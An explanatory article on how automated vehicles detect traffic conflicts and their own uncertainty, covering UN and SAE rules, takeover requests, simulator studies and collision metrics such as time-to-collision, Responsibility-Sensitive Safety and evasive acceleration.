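# Conflict detection for autonomous vehicles: how systems recognise that they are uncertain about how to proceed

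## What counts as a conflict for an automated vehicle?

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which hardware and software do some or all of the driving. Conflict detection is how such a vehicle recognises trouble early enough to brake, stop or bring in a person. The word "conflict" has different meanings in two research fields, and an automated vehicle needs to detect both kinds. In traffic safety, a conflict occurs when road users are heading for a collision. In research on how people and automated cars share control, one occurs when the car's software cannot work out how to proceed.

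### How the vehicle drives, and when it stops driving

Driving software usually works in stages. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) collect raw data, which a perception stage turns into a description of the lane lines, vehicles and pedestrians around the car. A prediction stage estimates where the other road users will be a few seconds later. A planning stage then picks a path and a speed, which the steering, brakes and motor carry out. Some newer systems merge several of these stages into one neural network. In either design, early mistakes affect how the car drives. For example, if perception places a lane line half a metre too far left, the car will drive too far left by the same amount.

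*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, divides the same work by timescale into operational and tactical functions. Operational functions run over milliseconds, such as the small steering inputs that keep a car in its lane. Tactical functions run over seconds, such as choosing a lane or accepting a gap in traffic. Problems can arise in either kind of function, for example when a faded lane marking disrupts steering or a solid queue of lorries disrupts the decision to merge.

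Automated vehicles are usually classified by how much of the driving they do, using SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (standard J3016, 2021). Its scale runs from level 0, with no automation, to level 5, with full automation under all conditions. At level 2, the system steers and controls speed while a driver watches the road. At level 3, the system does all the driving under certain conditions, and the driver may do something else but must take over on request. A level 4 vehicle needs no driver as long as it stays within its set conditions.

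The important step for conflict detection is from level 2 to level 3. In Regulation No. 171, which covers level 2 systems, the UN (2024) accepts that a system may fail to recognise certain environmental conditions, because a driver is there to notice them. From level 3 upwards, nobody in the car has to be watching, and the system must manage every situation that can reasonably be expected within its operational design domain. This includes avoiding crashes.

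The operational design domain is the set of conditions the system was designed for, such as types of road, speeds, weather, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic. For example, UN Regulation No. 157 (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane on motorway-like roads. A driver may activate one only where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited and a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic. The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, but the 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h.

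Regulation No. 157 divides the events that take a vehicle to the edge of such a domain into planned and unplanned. Planned events are known in advance, such as the motorway exit at the end of the route. The UN's examples of unplanned events are road works, bad weather, an approaching emergency vehicle, missing lane markings and a load falling from a truck. In both cases the system has to issue a takeover request (the UN term is "transition demand"), which is a signal for the person in the vehicle to resume driving. If nobody responds, the system performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which normally brings the vehicle to a safe stop.

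These rules are still changing. A UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Under a UN notification dated 30 July (UN, 2026), contracting parties have six months to object to the new UN Regulation, so it remains a draft as of December.

### Road users on course to collide, and systems that are stuck

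The traffic-safety meaning of conflict goes back to a 1977 definition, which *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) credits to P. Cooper. Under this definition, a conflict is an observable situation in which two or more road users come so close in space and time that they risk colliding "if their movements remain unchanged". Usually somebody brakes or swerves, so most conflicts do not end in a crash, but every crash was a conflict until nobody could prevent it.

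Traffic engineers became interested in conflicts because crashes are rare, and collecting enough of them to judge a junction can take years, during which people get hurt. Conflicts are far more common and arise in the same way, so engineers count them instead, using measures such as time-to-collision. Jiao and colleagues note that traffic engineers and developers of automated vehicles have different names for these measures. Traffic engineers call them conflict or safety indicators and use them mainly to find out what causes collisions, while developers call them criticality metrics and use them to judge the risk to one particular vehicle. Both groups have to work without a clear boundary between safe and unsafe encounters.

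The other meaning appears in work on level 3 cars. *Injecting Conflict Situations in Autonomous Driving Simulation using CARLA* (Mihaylova, Reitmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a conflict as a situation in which the autonomous system is "uncertain how to proceed" and has to pass control to the driver. Such a conflict need not involve another road user, and a bystander could not observe it, because it depends on the software as much as on the street. Two cars from different makers can drive down the same lane a minute apart, and only one of them may have a conflict.

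Using "conflict" for both road users on course to collide and a system's uncertainty about how to proceed can be confusing, so separate terms are clearer. A traffic conflict occurs when road users are on course to collide. System uncertainty is the state in which the automated system cannot rely on its interpretation of the scene or its choice of action.

An automated vehicle can be uncertain about how to proceed even when there is no traffic conflict. For example, a level 3 car may be driving on an empty country motorway where traffic has worn away the lane lines. There is nothing to hit within a kilometre, but a system that steers by the lines can no longer reliably locate its lane. Under UN Regulation No. 157, missing lane markings are grounds for a takeover request.

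A conflict can also arise when the same car is on a freshly painted motorway at noon and another car cuts in sharply from the next lane. The sensors detect the other car at once and measure its distance and speed correctly, and the right response is clearly to brake. The system is not uncertain about anything, but the two cars will collide if neither changes speed. The harder the car has to brake, the more serious the conflict. Shedding a closing speed *v* within a gap *d* requires braking at *v*²/2*d*. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, a gap of 20 metres requires 2.5 m/s², which is ordinary firm braking, while a gap of 8 metres requires 6.25 m/s². Under Regulation No. 157, the risk of collision is "imminent" when braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot prevent it, as with the 8-metre gap. The system then performs an emergency manoeuvre by itself, because handing control to a driver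 who is reading would use up the remaining time.

A traffic conflict and unreliable perception can occur together. In thick fog, for example, a vehicle's sensors may miss a stationary lorry ahead. A system that monitors only for collisions would detect no problem, but one that also monitors the quality of its perception could detect that the fog has made it less reliable and might slow the vehicle down.

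### Limits and faults

System uncertainty can arise even when every component works. Mihaylova and colleagues distinguish conflicts caused by technical limits from those caused by faults. The system reaches a technical limit when the software has no solution for the situation, or when the only solution would break a traffic rule. A fault, such as a malfunctioning sensor, removes an ability that the system normally has.

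EU law makes a similar distinction. The European Commission defines a fault as an abnormal condition in hardware or software that can cause a failure, and uses "functional safety" to mean protection against hazards caused by malfunctions. "Operational safety" covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as missed detections, fog, shadows, low sun and foreseeable mistakes by people in or around the car.

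A component failure is often easier to detect than a technical limit, because engineers can test a component against its own specification. A dead camera sends no images, and a failing power supply shows up as a drop in voltage. Regulation No. 157 requires a continuous self-check that looks for such failures and also monitors how far the sensors can reliably detect objects. A technical limit often produces no such signal. A camera pointed at bare asphalt still delivers excellent images, and the software has to infer from their content that something it needs is missing.

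Under the UN rules, if the driving system or the vehicle has a severe failure, the system can start a minimal risk manoeuvre without waiting for the driver to take over. The loss of a single sensor counts as severe only if something else also affects safe operation.

In practice, faults are harder to distinguish from other problems than the definitions suggest. Low sun on a clean lens may make images as useless as mud on the lens would, but arguably only the mud is a fault.

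### Sorting situations by what they ask of the driver

For the person who has to respond to a takeover request, the time remaining and the difficulty of the task matter much more than whether a limit or a fault caused the request. *Testing Scenarios for Human Factors Research in Level 3 Automated Vehicles* (Gold, Naujoks et al., 2017) uses factors like these to classify the situations from earlier takeover experiments. The four factors are urgency (the time budget for solving the problem), predictability (how far the situation depends on other factors), criticality (the risk to safety) and driver response (the complexity of what the driver has to do).

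Mihaylova and colleagues used five situations from this classification. They listed only two of the four ratings, urgency and driver response, because these are most relevant to conflicts that a human has to resolve. A higher rating means a more urgent situation or a more complex response.

| Situation | Urgency | Driver response |
|---|---|---|
| Lane markings or other reference signals missing | 3 | 1 |
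| Total sensor failure | 3 | 1–2 |
| Road narrows | 3 | 2 |
| Danger zone or obstacle ahead | 3 | 1–3 |
| Lane change from entrance ramp not possible | 3 | 3 |

All five situations are equally urgent, so they differ mainly in the driver-response column. When the markings disappear, a driver who looks up can usually see where the road goes and keep following it. A blocked lane may require only braking, or it may require a swerve into the opposite lane, which presumably explains the wide range. At the end of an entrance ramp with no gap in the traffic, the driver has to judge several moving vehicles at once and has no good option, because stopping there is dangerous and continuing along the shoulder means crossing a solid line.

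A single urgency rating for each type of situation is harder to defend, because urgency also depends on the vehicle's speed and sensors. For *Behavioral and Physiological Responses to Takeovers in Different Scenarios*, Du, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put 40 drivers in a simulator and issued each takeover request 100 metres before an obstacle or a curve, a distance based on the range of a lidar sensor. For the same kinds of obstacle, that left drivers 6.39 seconds at 35 miles per hour but only 3.73 seconds at 60 miles per hour.

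Du and colleagues also sorted their situations by whether the driver had to keep the lane or change it. Missing markings and sensor errors both fell under lane keeping, although missing markings are a limit and sensor errors a fault. They staged all of these events on curves, because little happens on a straight road if the driver fails to take over. Giving missing markings a top urgency rating everywhere fits poorly with this, since the rating makes sense on a bend at speed but much less on a long straight.

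### Reproducing conflicts in a simulator

Missing lane markings have been a common example in this research for over a decade. In *The Effect of Urgency of Take-Over Requests During Highly Automated Driving*, Naujoks, Mai and Neukum used missing or ending motorway lines as their example of a system limit in a simulator experiment with 16 participants. In *Conflict Simulation for Shared Autonomy in Autonomous Driving*, Reitmann, Topp and colleagues (2024) began with the same case when they built a tool for simulating conflicts and a simple detector to go with it.

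The toolkit that Mihaylova and colleagues published a year later extends this to all five situations in the table. It runs on CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and lets a test person sit in the virtual car, watch it drive and take over. A researcher selects a map, a starting point, a destination, the weather and the amount of sensor noise in a configuration file, and the toolkit stages the conflict:

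- For missing markings, the car starts on a stretch of one of CARLA's standard towns where the lines run out, with a lead time of about 30 seconds. A variant keeps the lines intact and adds heavy rain at sunset. A custom track offers lines that are dirty, partly covered or in unusual colours, on straight and winding roads.
- For sensor failure, the software adds random (Gaussian) noise to the camera image.
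- For a narrowing road, a parked vehicle covers part of the lane. Turned sideways, the same vehicle blocks the lane completely.
- For the impossible merge, the team had to build its own motorway, because CARLA's maps follow the American type of highway and the case that they wanted was European.

A simple lane-detection model steers the car. It attaches a probability to the lane markings that it detects, and this number, the perception confidence, appears on the screen together with the speed and the predicted path. When it drops below one adjustable value the driver sees a warning, and below another a critical message. The takeover request itself, a text with an optional sound, depends on a threshold that the researcher also sets. (The paper has the model's "uncertainty" falling below that threshold, evidently a slip for its confidence.)

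This mechanism suits some of the five situations better than others. Worn lines, rain and camera noise all degrade lane detection directly, so confidence falls and triggers the request. A car parked across the lane may hide some of the paint, but the lines leading up to it can be perfectly clear, and lane confidence may stay high until impact. Confidence may also stay high on the entrance ramp, where the markings are visible but no lawful move is available. Lane confidence measures uncertainty about only one part of the scene, so the system needs a different detector to recognise that it is uncertain about what to do next.

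The sensor-failure case is also milder than its name in the table suggests, because the category is total failure and a noisy image still shows part of the scene. The team chose a basic lane-detection model for its simplicity and does not present it as state of the art. The toolkit is meant for experiments with drivers, and the team reports no figures on how often its requests come at the right moment.

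### How to judge a detector

A miss is a real problem that the detector does not report, and a false alarm is a report when there is no real problem. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that the detector reports. Specificity is the share of problem-free moments in which it reports nothing.

Sensitivity and specificity are both needed, but even together they can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose a car drives over 1,000 sections of road and the lane markings are unreadable on 20 of them. The detector flags 18 of the 20, a sensitivity of 90 per cent. It correctly leaves 931 of the other 980 unflagged, a specificity of 95 per cent. But it also raises 49 false alarms, so almost three in four of its 67 alerts to the driver are false. This proportion rises as the problem becomes rarer. A lower confidence threshold would reduce the false alarms but increase the misses.

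Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a lane detector is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the lines to which it gives a confidence of 0.9 are really there. A well-calibrated system can still fail to detect problems. In the example above, the markings are readable on 98 per cent of the sections, so a program that always reports 0.98 would be perfectly calibrated but would never find a problem. Conversely, a network that gives 0.9 to every readable line and 0.8 to every unreadable one is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.85 separates the two groups without error.

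Low confidence can come from data uncertainty or model uncertainty. Data uncertainty comes from noisy or ambiguous input, such as a line under standing water at night. More training does not remove it, because the information is not in the image. Model uncertainty comes from gaps in what the network has learned, and suitable training examples can reduce it. A network trained only on CARLA's American-style highways would have such a gap at a European entrance ramp, even in perfect light. Researchers call input that is unlike anything in the training data "out-of-distribution". Such input is a particular problem for a detector that relies on the network's own confidence score, because the score can still be high.

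## How does a vehicle work out that it is on course to collide?

Detecting a traffic conflict means predicting a collision while the road users are still some distance apart. Aviation had to solve this problem before the car industry did. Kuchar and Yang (1997), in *Survey of Conflict Detection and Resolution Modeling Methods*, compared 33 models for keeping vehicles apart, nearly all of them for aircraft and three for ships. Their second review, in 2000, covered 68. They broke the task into steps that apply equally well to a car:

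1. Estimate the present state. Sensors measure where everyone is and how fast they are moving, always with some error.
2. Project that state into the future, using a model of how the vehicles move.
3. Combine the projections into a metric, such as the time until the closest approach or the distance by which two vehicles will miss each other.
4. Compare the metric with a threshold to decide whether action is necessary.
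5. Choose a response.

TCAS, the collision avoidance system on airliners, works with very little information. It measures the distance to another aircraft and how quickly that distance is shrinking. It raises an alert when the remaining time falls below a threshold, without using the other aircraft's bearing in its alerting logic. TCAS then searches a set of possible climbs and descents for the gentlest one that gives adequate protection.

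The last two steps are hard to separate, because the latest moment to act depends on the action. A car approaching a stationary obstacle at 25 m/s needs 52 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s². If it steered instead, with a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², it could move two metres sideways within about 25 metres of road. A system that can only brake therefore has to decide much earlier than one that can also steer.

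### Three ways to project the present forward

Kuchar and Yang regarded the projection step as the most important difference between the models. A nominal projection assumes that an aircraft will continue its current motion, such as its velocity or turn rate. This is simple and gives a reasonable first estimate, but aircraft do not always move as predicted, and this matters more the further ahead the projection reaches.

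In a worst-case projection, the other aircraft makes the most harmful manoeuvre it can, such as a turn straight towards its neighbour. This puts a bound on what can happen and suits aircraft that have to stay within a fixed corridor. But the harmful manoeuvre may be extremely unlikely, and leaving room for it everywhere could severely reduce the traffic an airspace can carry.

A probabilistic projection contains many possible futures, each weighted by its likelihood. Kuchar and Yang thought it a reasonable balance between the other two kinds of projection, because a designer can directly trade off safety against unnecessary alerts. But they also noted that the probabilities are hard to obtain, and that operators may have less confidence in a system whose logic is hard to explain to them.

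Of the 33 models, 18 used nominal projection, nine used probabilistic projection and six used worst-case projection. The three systems already in operation, including TCAS, all used nominal projection.

### The same steps on the road

Reviews of research on road vehicles cover the same steps, though each tends to concentrate on one or two. Hu, Ou and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Research on Traffic Conflicts Based on Intelligent Vehicles*, deal mainly with the first step. They distinguish vehicles that perceive the scene themselves, vehicles that learn about it through communication, and vehicles that do both. They focus mainly on urban intersections, where communication is attractive because a radio message can report a car that a building hides from cameras.

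*A survey on motion prediction and risk assessment for intelligent vehicles* (Lefèvre, Vasquez and Laugier, 2014) distinguishes three kinds of motion model for the projection step. Physics-based models project a vehicle's current motion forward. Manoeuvre-based models first identify what a driver is doing, such as turning left, and predict the path from that. Interaction-aware models also account for how road users affect one another.

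A simpler check is whether two planned paths cross at all. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, describe this as a straightforward way to tell which drivers will have to deal with each other. They also note that at a junction with traffic lights, the paths of two drivers on different arms may cross even though one has a green light and the other is stopped at a red. Software that checks the paths but not the lights would wrongly report a conflict.

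*Collision Avoidance* (Dahl, Rodrigues de Campos and colleagues, 2019) sorts methods of threat assessment, roughly the second to fourth steps, into five families: metrics that assume a single behaviour, optimisation methods, formal methods, probabilistic frameworks and data-driven methods. The first family is close to nominal projection, and formal methods usually analyse a worst case. Data-driven methods, which learn a risk score from recorded driving, had no real counterpart among the aircraft models of 1997. The paper compares the families by how much computation they need, how robust they are and which applications they suit.

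### Time, gaps and braking

Time-to-collision is the most widely used metric. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces it to work by Hayward in 1972. When one vehicle follows another, it is the gap divided by the closing speed:

TTC = *d* / (*v*₁ − *v*₂)

Here *d* is the gap, *v*₁ is the follower's speed and *v*₂ is the leader's speed. If the follower is no faster than the leader, the time-to-collision is infinite.

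Suppose a car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) is 40 metres behind another travelling at 15 m/s. The closing speed is 10 m/s, so the time-to-collision is 4 seconds.

The second metric is the deceleration that the follower needs to avoid a collision. If the leader is braking too, its deceleration, *b*, comes on top of what it takes to shed the closing speed within the gap:

*a*req = (*v*₁ − *v*₂)² / 2*d* + *b*

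The formula holds as long as the leader is still moving when the two speeds become equal. In the example the leader is not braking, so the follower needs to brake at 100/80 = 1.25 m/s², which most passengers would hardly notice. If the leader were slowing at 1 m/s², the follower would need to brake at 2.25 m/s².

These two numbers can also be used to calculate how long the follower can wait before braking. At its hardest braking, say 6 m/s², it loses the 10 m/s within 8.3 metres, so it could hold its speed for another 3.2 seconds and still avoid the leader. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021), a review of several dozen such metrics, lists this one as "time to brake".

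Time-to-collision works much less well where paths cross. For example, two cars approaching a junction at right angles, both at 15 m/s, might be 2.0 and 2.4 seconds from the crossing point. Software that treats the cars as points calculates an infinite time-to-collision, because they never occupy the same place at the same time. Yet when the first car reaches the crossing point, the second is only six metres away from it, little more than a car's length. Westhofen and colleagues explain that using the cars' real outlines in the calculation reduces this problem but does not remove it.

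Post-encroachment time suits crossings better. It is the time between the moment when the first road user leaves the area that both paths cross and the moment when the second enters it:

PET = *t*entry,2 − *t*exit,1

If a cyclist clears the area where their paths cross at 3.0 seconds and a car enters it at 4.2 seconds, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 seconds. Traffic engineers can measure this from a recording, but a moving car has to predict it from expected arrival times because the second road user has not arrived yet.

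### When the leader brakes hard

A nominal projection, which assumes the leader stays at 15 m/s, gives a time-to-collision of 4 seconds and a required deceleration of 1.25 m/s². By these figures, the situation needs attention but is not urgent.

Suppose the leader now brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower does the same after a reaction time of one second. The leader stops after 15²/12 = 18.75 metres. The follower covers 25 metres before it starts to brake and another 25²/12 = 52.1 metres while braking, for a total of 77.1 metres. It therefore needed a gap of about 58 metres, the difference between the two distances. With a gap of 40 metres, it hits the leader at almost 15 m/s, or 53 km/h.

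The worst case is therefore already unsafe. A worst-case detector would have reported the conflict about 1.8 seconds earlier, when the gap was 58 metres. Even without an emergency stop, the vehicles would collide if the leader braked steadily at more than about 3 m/s², assuming the same reaction time.

### Reachable sets

A worst-case projection needs limits on how road users can move, because every gap would be too small if the vehicle ahead could stop instantly or jump sideways. One way to apply these limits is to compute a reachable set, which contains every position that a road user could occupy at a given time without exceeding limits on acceleration and steering.

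If the leader in the example can brake at up to 6 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s², then two seconds from now it will be between 18 and 34 metres ahead of its present position. If the follower holds its speed, its front bumper will then be 10 metres beyond the leader's present position, which is still clear of the set. The bumper enters the set at about 2.3 seconds, so the software cannot certify a plan to hold speed for longer than that. The real calculation also covers sideways movement and every other road user nearby.

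The space that another car could occupy grows quickly, and after a few seconds it can fill the road. Software can shrink this space by ruling out unlawful behaviour. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) demonstrates this with a no-passing sign. The method computes all the space that the other car could occupy, then removes the parts it could reach only by breaking the rule. This gives the automated car a better chance of finding a safe path.

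*SanDRA* (2025) describes a system in which a large language model chooses driving actions and reachability analysis checks them. In parallel, the system computes fail-safe plans that end in a state the car can keep safe indefinitely, such as following the vehicle ahead under a cruise controller that has been proved correct. The guarantee covers everything other road users might do within the assumed traffic rules and motion limits. It is weaker than a guarantee that doesn't assume others obey the rules, because it doesn't cover a driver who overtakes despite a no-overtaking sign.

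The amount of computation required is another obstacle. *Reachable Sets-based Trajectory Planning Combining Reinforcement Learning and iLQR* (2025) lists high memory use, long computing times in complex scenes and dependence on accurate predictions as open problems. Researchers are still working on speed. In *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty* (2026), for example, the reachable sets depend on direction, and the software recomputes them together with the planned path at every update.

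### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a maker of driver assistance technology, set limits on the worst case in a different way. They wanted a safety argument that did not depend on test mileage. They calculated that showing a fatality rate of one per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that any change to the software would mean starting again.

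Under the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model, an automated car should never cause a crash. The model does not promise that the car will never be in one, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with others on every side, cannot ensure that none of them hits it. The model formalises the duty of care in tort law, under which people must take reasonable care not to harm others. A driver may therefore rely on reasonable assumptions about how badly others will behave.

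For one car behind another, these assumptions lead to a minimum safe distance:

*d*min = *v*₁ρ + ½*a*acc ρ² + (*v*₁ + ρ*a*acc)² / 2*b*₁ − *v*₂² / 2*b*₂

Here ρ is the follower's response time, *a*acc is the most it could accelerate during that time, *b*₁ is the braking it is certain to achieve afterwards, and *b*₂ is the hardest braking expected from the leader. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. With a response time of one second, no acceleration and braking of 6 m/s² for both cars, the formula gives the 58 metres in the example.

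As long as the gap exceeds *d*min, the car may drive freely within its limits. When the gap becomes too small, the situation counts as dangerous and the car must make what the model calls a "proper response". After the response time, it must brake at *b*₁ or harder until the distance is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which starts at a safe distance and always responds this way never hits the car ahead, provided that the car ahead does not reverse or brake harder than *b*₂. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, sees the approach less as a driving method than as a way to break safety down into conditions that software can check.

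The rules also have to work in traffic with more than two cars. Kuchar and Yang warned that solving conflicts pair by pair can fail, since an aircraft that climbs away from one neighbour may climb into another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues avoid this problem for cars in a line. Each pair of cars yields an upper limit on acceleration, and a car that obeys the lowest limit satisfies them all. They left out a duty to speed up when another car approaches fast from behind, because it could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front.

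Everything then depends on the assumed values. Changing them one at a time in the example shows how much:

| Assumption changed | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None (1 s response, both cars brake at 6 m/s²) | 58 m |
| Follower responds in 0.5 s | 46 m |
| Leader may brake at 8 m/s² | 63 m |
| Follower may accelerate at 2 m/s² while responding | 68 m |
| Leader may stop instantly | 77 m |
| Follower can be sure of only 4 m/s² | 84 m |

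Larger distances cover more possible situations, but they also slow the car and make it more of an obstacle to others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and argue that regulators should set the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads. Westhofen and colleagues report that the model still misses some edge cases in braking and on varying slopes and surfaces, and leaves out uncertainty in perception.

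### Putting a probability on the braking

The example looks mild under the nominal projection but dangerous under the worst-case one. The two projections differ only in the leader's assumed behaviour, so the next step is to estimate how likely each behaviour is.

Suppose the leader has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its speed, an 8 per cent chance of braking at 2 m/s² and a 2 per cent chance of braking at 6 m/s². The follower again waits one second and then brakes at 6 m/s². In the first case, the follower slows down in good time. In the second, the gap shrinks to 11 metres and then grows again. Only the third ends in a crash, so the collision probability is 2 per cent.

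Westhofen and colleagues give the general form of this calculation for a car with several possible paths of its own:

*P* = Σᵢ Σⱼ χᵢⱼ *p*ᵢ *q*ⱼ

The car follows its path *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, and the other road users follow their combined path *j* with probability *q*ⱼ. The term χᵢⱼ is 1 if those two paths lead to a collision and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the total probability of the path combinations that lead to a collision.

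The collision probability depends on the car's own plan as much as on the other driver. If the follower brakes at 5 m/s² immediately, and at 6 m/s² after the first second, it stops about three metres short of the leader even when the leader brakes hard, so the collision probability for that plan is zero. But the passengers feel sharp braking every time, although the leader brakes hard only one time in fifty.

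Road users in real traffic can take many more paths than the three in this illustration. Some methods draw large numbers of random control inputs for every road user, favour those that lead to plausible paths, and count how often the vehicles overlap. Others divide a reachable set into cells and compute the probability that a road user will be in each cell at each time step. This keeps the broad coverage of a worst-case method but gives unlikely outcomes less weight than likely ones.

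None of this supplies the 2 per cent figure. A system that assumes 2 per cent and acts above 1 per cent will brake unnecessarily if the true figure is 0.2 per cent, and will underestimate the danger fivefold if it is 10 per cent. The true figure also changes with traffic density, the weather and what is happening in front of the lead vehicle.

### Why fixed thresholds fail

Whichever projection a system uses, it needs a threshold. Earlier studies of traffic conflicts used time-to-collision thresholds of 1.5, 2 and 3 seconds, according to *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The choice matters more because a given time-to-collision does not always mean the same danger.

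If the vehicle ahead holds a constant speed, the deceleration needed to avoid hitting it equals the closing speed divided by twice the time-to-collision. At a time-to-collision threshold of 3 seconds, a car closing at 3 m/s, as in slow traffic, needs to brake at only 0.5 m/s². A car closing at 30 m/s on a stationary queue needs 5 m/s², the value at which UN Regulation No. 157 classes a collision as imminent. A single threshold will therefore either produce needless alerts in slow traffic or alert too late at high closing speeds.

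A threshold on required deceleration solves that problem but does not account for the road surface. A car can easily brake at 1.25 m/s² on dry asphalt, but not on ice that allows only 1 m/s². Some systems therefore divide the required braking by the available braking. This ratio, called the brake threat number, is 0.21 when the car needs 1.25 m/s² and 6 m/s² is available. If the ratio is 1 or above, braking alone cannot prevent the crash.

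The right time-to-collision threshold also depends on who is on the road. Pedestrians often pass close to cars safely, and Cheng and colleagues point out that these encounters produce short times-to-collision. A system with a threshold low enough to exclude them reacts late when a pedestrian really is about to be hit. The right threshold can also differ between human and automated drivers because their reaction times differ. Li, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Threat Assessment Techniques in Intelligent Vehicles*, conclude that the metric should fit the driving task and conditions, and Westhofen and colleagues recommend combining several metrics at urban intersections.

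Engineers had faced the same difficulty in aviation. Kuchar and Yang noted that some encounters take longer to resolve than others, and that a time threshold does not directly account for their geometry. Engineers chose a compromise threshold by analysing many types of encounter.

### Measuring the effort needed to escape

Cheng and colleagues propose to measure how hard a collision would be to avoid, in whichever direction is easiest. Their metric, evasive acceleration, starts from the path of one road user relative to the other, **r**₀(*s*), where *s* is the time from now. It then adds a constant acceleration **a** to this relative motion. The evasive acceleration is the smallest **a** that prevents any overlap:

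EA = min |**a**|, such that **r**₀(*s*) + ½**a***s*² stays outside the collision set for all *s* from 0 to *T*

The collision set contains all relative positions where the two road users' outlines overlap, and *T* is the length of the projection. Because the acceleration is relative, it does not matter which road user brakes or swerves, or how they divide the acceleration between them. An acceleration of zero means that they will miss each other anyway.

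In the car-following example, avoiding a collision by braking takes 1.25 m/s². But if both cars are two metres wide and exactly in line, the follower can also avoid the leader by moving two metres sideways within the 4 seconds. That takes 2 × 2/4² = 0.25 m/s², so the evasive acceleration is a fifth of the required braking. This figure is reasonable on an empty motorway with a free lane alongside, but far too low if there is a lorry in that lane, because the metric considers only two road users at a time and treats every direction as equally easy. Cheng and colleagues note both limitations and add that the metric does not measure how severe a collision would be.

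The projection is nominal. To avoid relying on a single motion model, the team projects each of the two road users both continuing straight and keeping its current rate of turn, then averages the four combinations. The calculation takes about 5 milliseconds per frame.

One benefit of using evasive acceleration is that it falls as a conflict resolves. In a recorded merge at an intersection, it rose to 1.21 m/s² and began to fall once one driver was braking firmly enough. By contrast, two variants of time-to-collision were lowest, indicating the most danger, when the evasive acceleration had already fallen to 0.07 m/s². They reached 1.37 and 1.64 seconds, then jumped to infinity.

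For a larger test, Cheng and colleagues used 658 reconstructed crashes and 44,180 encounters without a crash, from recordings made in Germany, China and the United States. They set each metric's threshold so that the same share of harmless encounters would trigger it, and measured how long before impact a lasting warning began. The median lead times were:

| Harmless encounters that trigger a warning | Evasive acceleration | Two-dimensional time-to-collision | Ordinary time-to-collision | Required deceleration |
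|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 s | 1.5 s | 0.7 s | 0.5 s |
| 5% | 1.6 s | 1.2 s | 0.7 s | 0.4 s |
| 1% | 1.2 s | 0.6 s | 0.4 s | 0.3 s |
| 0.5% | 1.1 s | 0.5 s | 0.3 s | 0.2 s |

In city traffic, the loosest of these settings would produce an alert about every 4 minutes and the strictest about every 77 minutes. The advantage of evasive acceleration is therefore greatest at the settings a driver might tolerate. The crashes and the harmless encounters come from different sources, which could exaggerate how well any metric separates them, although all the metrics were tested on the same data. The metrics also used complete tracks of both road users, which a car's own sensors do not always provide.

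Evasive acceleration still needs a threshold, which the team had to take from recorded traffic. It also predicts crashes less well further ahead. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it removed 55 per cent of the statistical uncertainty about whether a crash would follow, but at 3 seconds it removed only 11 per cent. The other metrics did worse at both times. Presumably many of these crashes depended on something a driver had not yet done, which is hard to predict from the positions and speeds of two vehicles.

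## Can a vehicle learn to recognise danger from recorded driving?

Recordings of real traffic can help avoid the weaknesses of fixed thresholds, because they show what distances people normally keep at a junction, on a wet road or during a lane change. But they contain very few crashes. The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study recorded about two million miles of American driving in the early 2000s, and its event database holds only 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes. A method therefore has to learn about danger mainly from driving in which nothing went wrong, or make very good use of a few hundred crashes and near-crashes.

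### Conflicts as extreme cases of normal driving

In their 2024 paper on conflict detection, Jiao and colleagues chose to learn from normal driving. They treat a traffic conflict as an extreme event for its context, meaning that the road users are much closer together than people usually are in the same circumstances. The method has three steps:

1. Describe the context. In their experiment this included the speeds and lengths of both vehicles, their relative speed and heading, and the direction in which the other vehicle lies.
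2. Learn the usual distribution of gaps in that context. A statistical model fills in between similar contexts, so it does not need many recordings of every exact combination.
3. Calculate how far the present gap lies in the lower tail of that distribution.

For the second step, they assume that the logarithm of the gap follows a normal distribution, because earlier studies found that this "lognormal" shape fits the distances between road users well. The share of gaps shorter than *s* is then

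*F*(*s*) = Φ((ln *s* − μ) / σ)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the gap, and both depend on the context. The function Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value.

The third step uses extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maximums and minimums. If *n* other encounters take place in the same context, the chance that all of them have a larger gap than *s* is (1 − *F*(*s*))ⁿ. The conflict intensity is the value of *n* at which this chance is one half:

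*n* = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *F*(*s*))

Suppose a car is closing on another at 10 m/s on a motorway, and that the median gap in this context is 60 metres with a σ of 0.4. (These values are invented.) The intensity then rises steeply as the gap shrinks:

| Gap | Share of gaps that are shorter | Conflict intensity *n* | log₁₀ *n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 40 m | 16% | 4 | 0.6 |
| 20 m | 0.3% | 230 | 2.4 |
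| 15 m | 0.03% | 2,600 | 3.4 |

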